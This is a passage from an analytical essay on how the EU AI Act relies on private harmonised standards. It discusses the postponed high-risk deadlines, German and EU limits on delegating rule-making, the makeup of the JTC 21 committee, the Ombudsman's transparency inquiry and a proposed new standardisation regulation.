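The package is open to objection on two grounds. Experts who receive a nearly finished text have less influence than those who help to write it, and this matters most to those left out of the small group. The treatment of comments is more troubling, because the first version of the standard could appear with a serious gap that somebody had pointed out during the enquiry. The Commission's assessment would then be the only remaining check before that version gave rise to a presumption of conformity. CEN and CENELEC reply that the enquiry stays open to everyone and that they consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and environmental interests. They also had to deal with the timing, since a slow and inclusive procedure helps hardly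 anyone if the duties begin before the standards are ready. Still, the public check at the end needs to be stricter when the private procedure is sped up.

The legislators eased the pressure by changing the dates on which the high-risk duties begin. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. The duties would have begun a fixed time after the Commission confirmed that standards or other aids were available, with a final date in case they never were. The progress of private drafting would therefore have helped determine when a public law took effect. Parliament and the Council of the EU chose fixed dates instead and approved the text on 16 and 29 June 2026. It became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* and entered into force on 27 July 2026.

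| High-risk systems | Original start of the duties | Start now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation gives the late standards as one reason for the postponement. It also cites missing guidance, missing common specifications and the slow creation of national authorities, which were delays by public bodies. The regulation's preamble says that the Commission should have the supporting measures in place in time and give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Both are sensible descriptions of what guarantee responsibility requires, but a preamble does not create binding duties.

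Postponement fits none of the three German levels. When private actors failed to deliver, the state neither wrote the rules itself nor insisted on the original date. The equivalent in telecommunications would be to let the remote valley wait for its telephone line until a company was ready to build it. Other laws, such as the GDPR and the rules on product safety, still protect people in the meantime. But the delay will have some lasting effect, because the Act does not apply to high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin unless their design changes significantly. A company that launches recruitment software in November 2027 can keep selling the same design to private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

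The first standard, EN 18286, arrived shortly after the amendments. It covers quality management and replaces the rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for the purposes of Article 17. It still went through the formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026 according to CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC announced its publication in July, in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The Commission's decision to cite it took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

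As of early December 2026, EN 18286 appears to be the only standard cited for the Act. The standard on risk management, *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for enquiry in May. The standards on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and cybersecurity, *prEN 18282* (2026), were also still drafts in mid-2026.

Even the effect of EN 18286 is not entirely clear. Article 40 attaches the presumption of conformity to the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, whereas quality management comes under Article 17. The European Commission's 2025 request covers Article 17 too, but its recital on the presumption mentions only Articles 9 to 15. The Commission evidently believes the presumption can extend to Article 17, because it examined ISO/IEC 42001 on that basis, and a sentence the Omnibus added to Article 40 suggests the same.

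The stadium camera company's right to assess its own systems depends on standards for Articles 8 to 15, which a quality management standard does not cover. If the Commission cites no further standards in the Official Journal and adopts no common specifications before 2 December 2027, the company will need a notified body for any new system it launches from that date.

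## How far may safety rules be left to industry bodies?

The AI Act calls for "appropriate" accuracy and "acceptable" risk, and largely leaves a private committee to work out what these words mean in practice. German and EU courts have limited how far public institutions may delegate such decisions. The German limits do not bind the EU, so applying them to the AI Act is an inference. They are still useful because German judges developed them for a similar problem, how safe a nuclear reactor has to be.

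### What a German parliament must decide itself

Under the Wesentlichkeitstheorie ("theory of essential matters"), parliament must make essential decisions itself rather than leave them to the administration. The Federal Constitutional Court developed this rule in the 1970s from the principles of democracy and the rule of law. The court considers a decision essential above all when it affects how people can exercise their fundamental rights. If parliament may not leave such a decision even to a ministry, it can hardly leave it to a private association, which, unlike a ministry, is not accountable to parliament.

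The state must also protect life and health. Article 2 of the Basic Law limits what the state itself may do to people, but the Federal Constitutional Court held in its 1975 abortion judgment that the state must protect life from other people as well. Technical safety usually falls under this duty because the danger comes from a company's product or plant.

Both rules were at issue in the Court's Kalkar decision of August 1978. The authorities had licensed a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and a nearby farmer sued. The Atomic Energy Act required the precautions necessary "according to the state of science and technology" but gave no figures. An administrative court in Münster doubted that parliament could leave so much open and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

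The Court upheld the statute. Parliament had to decide whether Germany would use nuclear energy, which it had done. It did not also have to set safety values for reactors. Fixed values would soon be out of date, whereas the statute's open wording obliged the authorities to keep up with the latest knowledge. The Court called this dynamic protection of fundamental rights. It added that nobody can demand absolute safety, and that citizens must accept the risks that remain beyond the limits of practical reason.

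The Kalkar decision supports the AI Act's use of general terms in the law, but it offers much less support for letting private bodies supply the detail. At Kalkar, a public authority applied the general terms to a particular reactor before it could operate, and courts could review the result. Under the AI Act, a company that sells recruitment software applies a private standard to its own product.

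Statutes that refer to private standards raise a separate difficulty in German law. Parliament knows what it is adopting when a statute names a particular edition, but if the statute makes a standard binding "as amended from time to time", the association that publishes the standard can change the law by issuing a new edition. The Constitutional Court has not banned all such dynamic references, but it does not allow parliament to subject citizens without limit to rules made outside the state.

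Legislators usually avoid the problem with a presumption. The Energy Industry Act, for example, requires electrical installations to follow the generally accepted rules of technology, and presumes that anyone who follows the rules of the electrical engineers' association VDE meets this requirement. The statutory requirement remains binding, and a court can find that a VDE rule is too outdated to satisfy it. The AI Act's presumption of conformity works in much the same way, but is somewhat safer because the Commission checks a particular edition of a standard before citing it.

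The German government also tried to influence how private standards are made. In June 1975 it signed a contract with DIN, recognising it as the national standards body and Germany's representative abroad. In return, DIN promised to take account of the public interest, to prioritise standards the government requests in that interest, and to give public authorities a place on its committees. The contract gave the government no veto over the content of standards and gave DIN no public powers. It does more to make the procedure fair than to make the resulting standards safe, so the state still has to check a standard before relying on it.

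### What the EU court requires of the Commission

The EU's limits on delegation go back to a 1958 case about scrap iron. The High Authority of the Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private-law bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers levies to subsidise imported scrap. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged the levies. The Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers, and must be able to review their use strictly against objective criteria. It said that delegating wide discretion "brings about an actual transfer of responsibility".

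Lawyers disagree on whether *Meroni* applies to harmonised standards. The usual argument against applying it is that standards are voluntary, so CEN and CENELEC exercise no public power in writing them. If *Meroni* does apply, the Commission must ensure that public bodies make the policy choices, and it must be able to review everything else. Two later judgments do not address *Meroni*, but they make the argument against applying it less convincing.

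In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard for crushed stone because the standard was part of EU law, even though a private body had written it. The Irish Supreme Court had referred the question after a Dublin youth centre built on stone containing pyrite cracked and the builder sued the supplier. The Court of Justice based its decision partly on the fact that the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the work on such standards. The Commission must therefore follow the drafting closely and check the finished standard before citing it.

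The Commission was slow to accept this. In January 2025 it told Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. In its later reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had been quoted incompletely and accepted that it has to monitor the process in detail. It also listed changes it had made since the judgment, including guidance for officials who check standards. It now cites standards in the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation.

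*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) concerned public access to harmonised standards. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for four of them, three on toys and one on nickel, and the Commission had refused because the standards bodies hold the copyright and sell them. The Court ruled that the public interest in knowing the law came first, so the Commission had to disclose the standards. The Commission takes the narrow view that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so drafts, minutes and experts' contributions may stay confidential. On that reading, anyone can now request EN 18286, the quality management standard, but not the papers showing how the committee arrived at it.

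### Value choices in technical language

The oldest product standards covered things like the strength of a toy or the chemicals in it. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* cites two French academics who say the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards as proof of compliance with fundamental rights. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation, who takes part in the standards work, asked how anyone could translate human rights into technical terms.

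Suppose a hundred men and a hundred women apply for jobs, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A program that picks exactly the qualified applicants makes no errors for either group, so it passes a test that requires equal error rates. It fails a test that requires equal selection rates, because it picks 50 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women. To pass, it would have to reject qualified men or select unqualified women. Statistics cannot determine which test is right, because that depends partly on why fewer women count as qualified and on whether an employer should have to make up for it.

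The reply is that the legislature has already set the aims and the Commission checks whether a standard meets them. EU equality law also still applies, whatever bias rules a standard contains. The dispute over ISO's definition of risk gives this reply some support. The Commission found the definition incompatible with the AI Act, and one expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it would have let companies balance profit against human rights. Nobody had challenged the definition in the international committee until JTC 21 examined it alongside the Act.

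But the reply works only where the Act specifies what is required. The Act defines risk, so the Commission could reject a definition that did not fit. It does not specify how large a remaining risk is "acceptable", or how large a difference between men and women a recruitment program may produce. On these points the Commission has to accept the committee's judgment or replace it with its own, and it says it may not interfere in technical content. Under *Meroni*, an institution may not delegate wide discretion. Yet in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened the inquiry into the AI standards, Teresa Anjinho wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

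A more defensible division would let the standard specify how to measure a difference between groups and require the company to report it. A public body would decide how large a difference is allowed.

### Who sits in JTC 21?

Letting a committee make value choices would matter less if its members represented everyone concerned. CEN and CENELEC publish no list of members, so Corporate Europe Observatory tried to identify them, mainly by searching LinkedIn. By January 2025 it had found 143 people who said they took part or were described by others as participants. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

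JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched the committee's own survey in March 2025. According to the European Commission, that survey found instead that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

The figures differ partly because the two counts cover different people. Company staff and consultants have a professional reason to list their committee work on LinkedIn, which may have inflated their share in the first count. The trade union confederation leads the task group that ran the survey, and people who care about inclusiveness may have been more willing to answer it. Sources also disagree on the committee's size. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that the committee had more than 200 experts, while Hennessy and Mügge cite a figure of over 1,000 in *European standardization in flux*.

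How consultants are classified may matter even more. Corporate Europe Observatory counted them with industry, but a self-employed consultant could well tick "independent" in a survey. If all 24 consultants in its sample did so, industry's share would fall from 55 to 38 per cent. The survey results are on an internal platform, so it is unknown whether this happened. The case for counting consultants with industry is that they do not have to disclose publicly who pays them.

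Neither figure measures influence very well, because national standards bodies make the final decisions. A 2022 EU amendment gave these bodies sole power to decide on standards requested by the Commission, which worried about the voting power of multinationals, particularly in ETSI, the third European standards organisation. But a multinational can join the national body of every country where it has an office. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the French, British and Dutch AI committees, and that Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. These leaders must present the position agreed at home, but they can help shape it. One expert recalled hearing people from seven countries voice similar opinions in a meeting, then realising that they all had the same line manager.

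The Commission replies that the work needs industry's knowledge and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also points to the organisations that EU law recognises as representatives of small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests. The small firms' organisation chairs the working group on risk and quality management. But these organisations have no vote, and their funding is modest. The trade union confederation receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all its standards work, including AI.

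The need for expertise justifies including industry, but not secrecy about who takes part. The Commission objects that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude AI companies from JTC 21. That is a good reason not to copy those rules, but experts can disclose their employers or clients and still take part. At present even the Commission can see only which national body appointed an expert, which makes it hard to know whether industry dominates.

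### Meeting the standard and missing its purpose

Even a committee with fair representation could write a standard that companies satisfy without achieving what the law intended. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, gave the example of bias. A standard may prescribe steps for detecting and correcting bias in the data, and a company can complete them all, but "the harm may still be there". Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, said that standards bodies tend to focus on process, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome.

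A numerical limit helps, but a system can still meet it without achieving the rule's purpose. If a standard allowed the stadium cameras one false match per thousand visitors, a system could comply with 0.5 false matches per thousand for 90% of visitors and 5.5 per thousand for the other 10%. The average is one per thousand, yet people in the smaller group are eleven times as likely to be stopped by mistake. Separate limits for each group would solve this, but only if the standard identified the right groups.

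The best reply is that meeting a standard does not give a company immunity. Authorities can rebut the presumption of conformity, and Article 82 of the Act lets them order measures against a system that meets all the requirements but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. They can therefore act even when the standard is bad, but they first have to notice the harm. A fan whom the cameras wrongly pick out sees only one mistake, and only somebody with data on many visitors could discover a pattern.

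The Commission can also intervene earlier, while the experts are still drafting. Hennessy and Mügge studied how it does this, using more than fifty documents and ten off-the-record interviews with policymakers, standard-setters and others. They understand from two JTC 21 experts that officials spoke up when drafts did not fit the Act, but they treat this with caution because they could not verify it. One policymaker told them that officials prevail in standard-setting through knowledge and argument rather than political pressure. If so, the Commission's influence depends on having staff who know as much as the companies' experts.

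Hennessy and Mügge also warn that too much control could damage the legitimacy of European standard-setting. They call the accelerated drafting of October 2025 unprecedented, and say it would be exceptional interference if the Commission had pressed for it. The worry is reasonable for the standards that industry writes for its own use, which make up about four-fifths of CEN and CENELEC's output. It is less convincing for harmonised standards, because the Court of Justice in *James Elliott* treated the Commission's control as one reason they count as law.

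### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory took its findings to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests. Anjinho opened the inquiry that September.

The Commission answered in February 2026 that releasing preparatory papers would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct also forbids participants from revealing who else took part. In April, European Ombudsman Anjinho wrote in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that important issues were unresolved. The *Public.Resource.Org* ruling had settled access to finished standards, but not to minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to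 discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness.

The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and its review of their standards was meaningful. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Two days later, her office announced the outcome in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), a title that stressed this request rather than the finding of no maladministration.

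The two parts of the outcome are compatible, because the Commission can meet the standards of good administration in supervising private rule-makers while the public still cannot see whose interests shaped the rules. The suggestions are not binding, so any change depends on the Commission, CEN and CENELEC.

### The proposal for a new standardisation regulation

On 6 October 2026, while the inquiry was still open, the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the one that has governed European standard-setting since 2012. It mainly wanted to speed up the process, cutting the average time for a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would set clearer deadlines and clarify when the Commission may use common specifications. Companies could also use interim drafting results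 to support their claim to conform, and other organisations could contribute standards or technical specifications.

These changes would shift responsibility both to the Commission and to private actors. Deadlines and clearer rules on common specifications would strengthen the Commission and make its fall-back responsibility easier to exercise. For AI, though, the effect depends on whether the new rules also change the restrictive conditions in Article 41 of the AI Act. Accepting specifications from other organisations would give more of the work to private actors, some of whom may have weaker rules on participation than CEN and CENELEC. That fits poorly with the 2022 amendment, which was meant to reduce the influence of multinationals. Unless the conditions for using interim results are strict, companies could also rely on a text before the public has commented on it.

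The first reactions to the proposal reflect each group's interests. Adach (*Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026) welcomed it on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open standards and open-source software. In a press release (EUbusiness, *New Standardisation Regulation*, 2026), the small-business association SMEunited objected that the proposal risks reducing small firms' role in standardisation to supporting EU legislation.

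The most useful demand on AI comes from the consumer organisation ANEC, which wants the Commission to keep final responsibility for whether standards comply with EU law and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, and to set up a permanent assessment unit with experts from several disciplines. Such a unit would be needed more if the proposal became law, because the Commission's few reviewers would then have to judge texts from several more organisations in less time.
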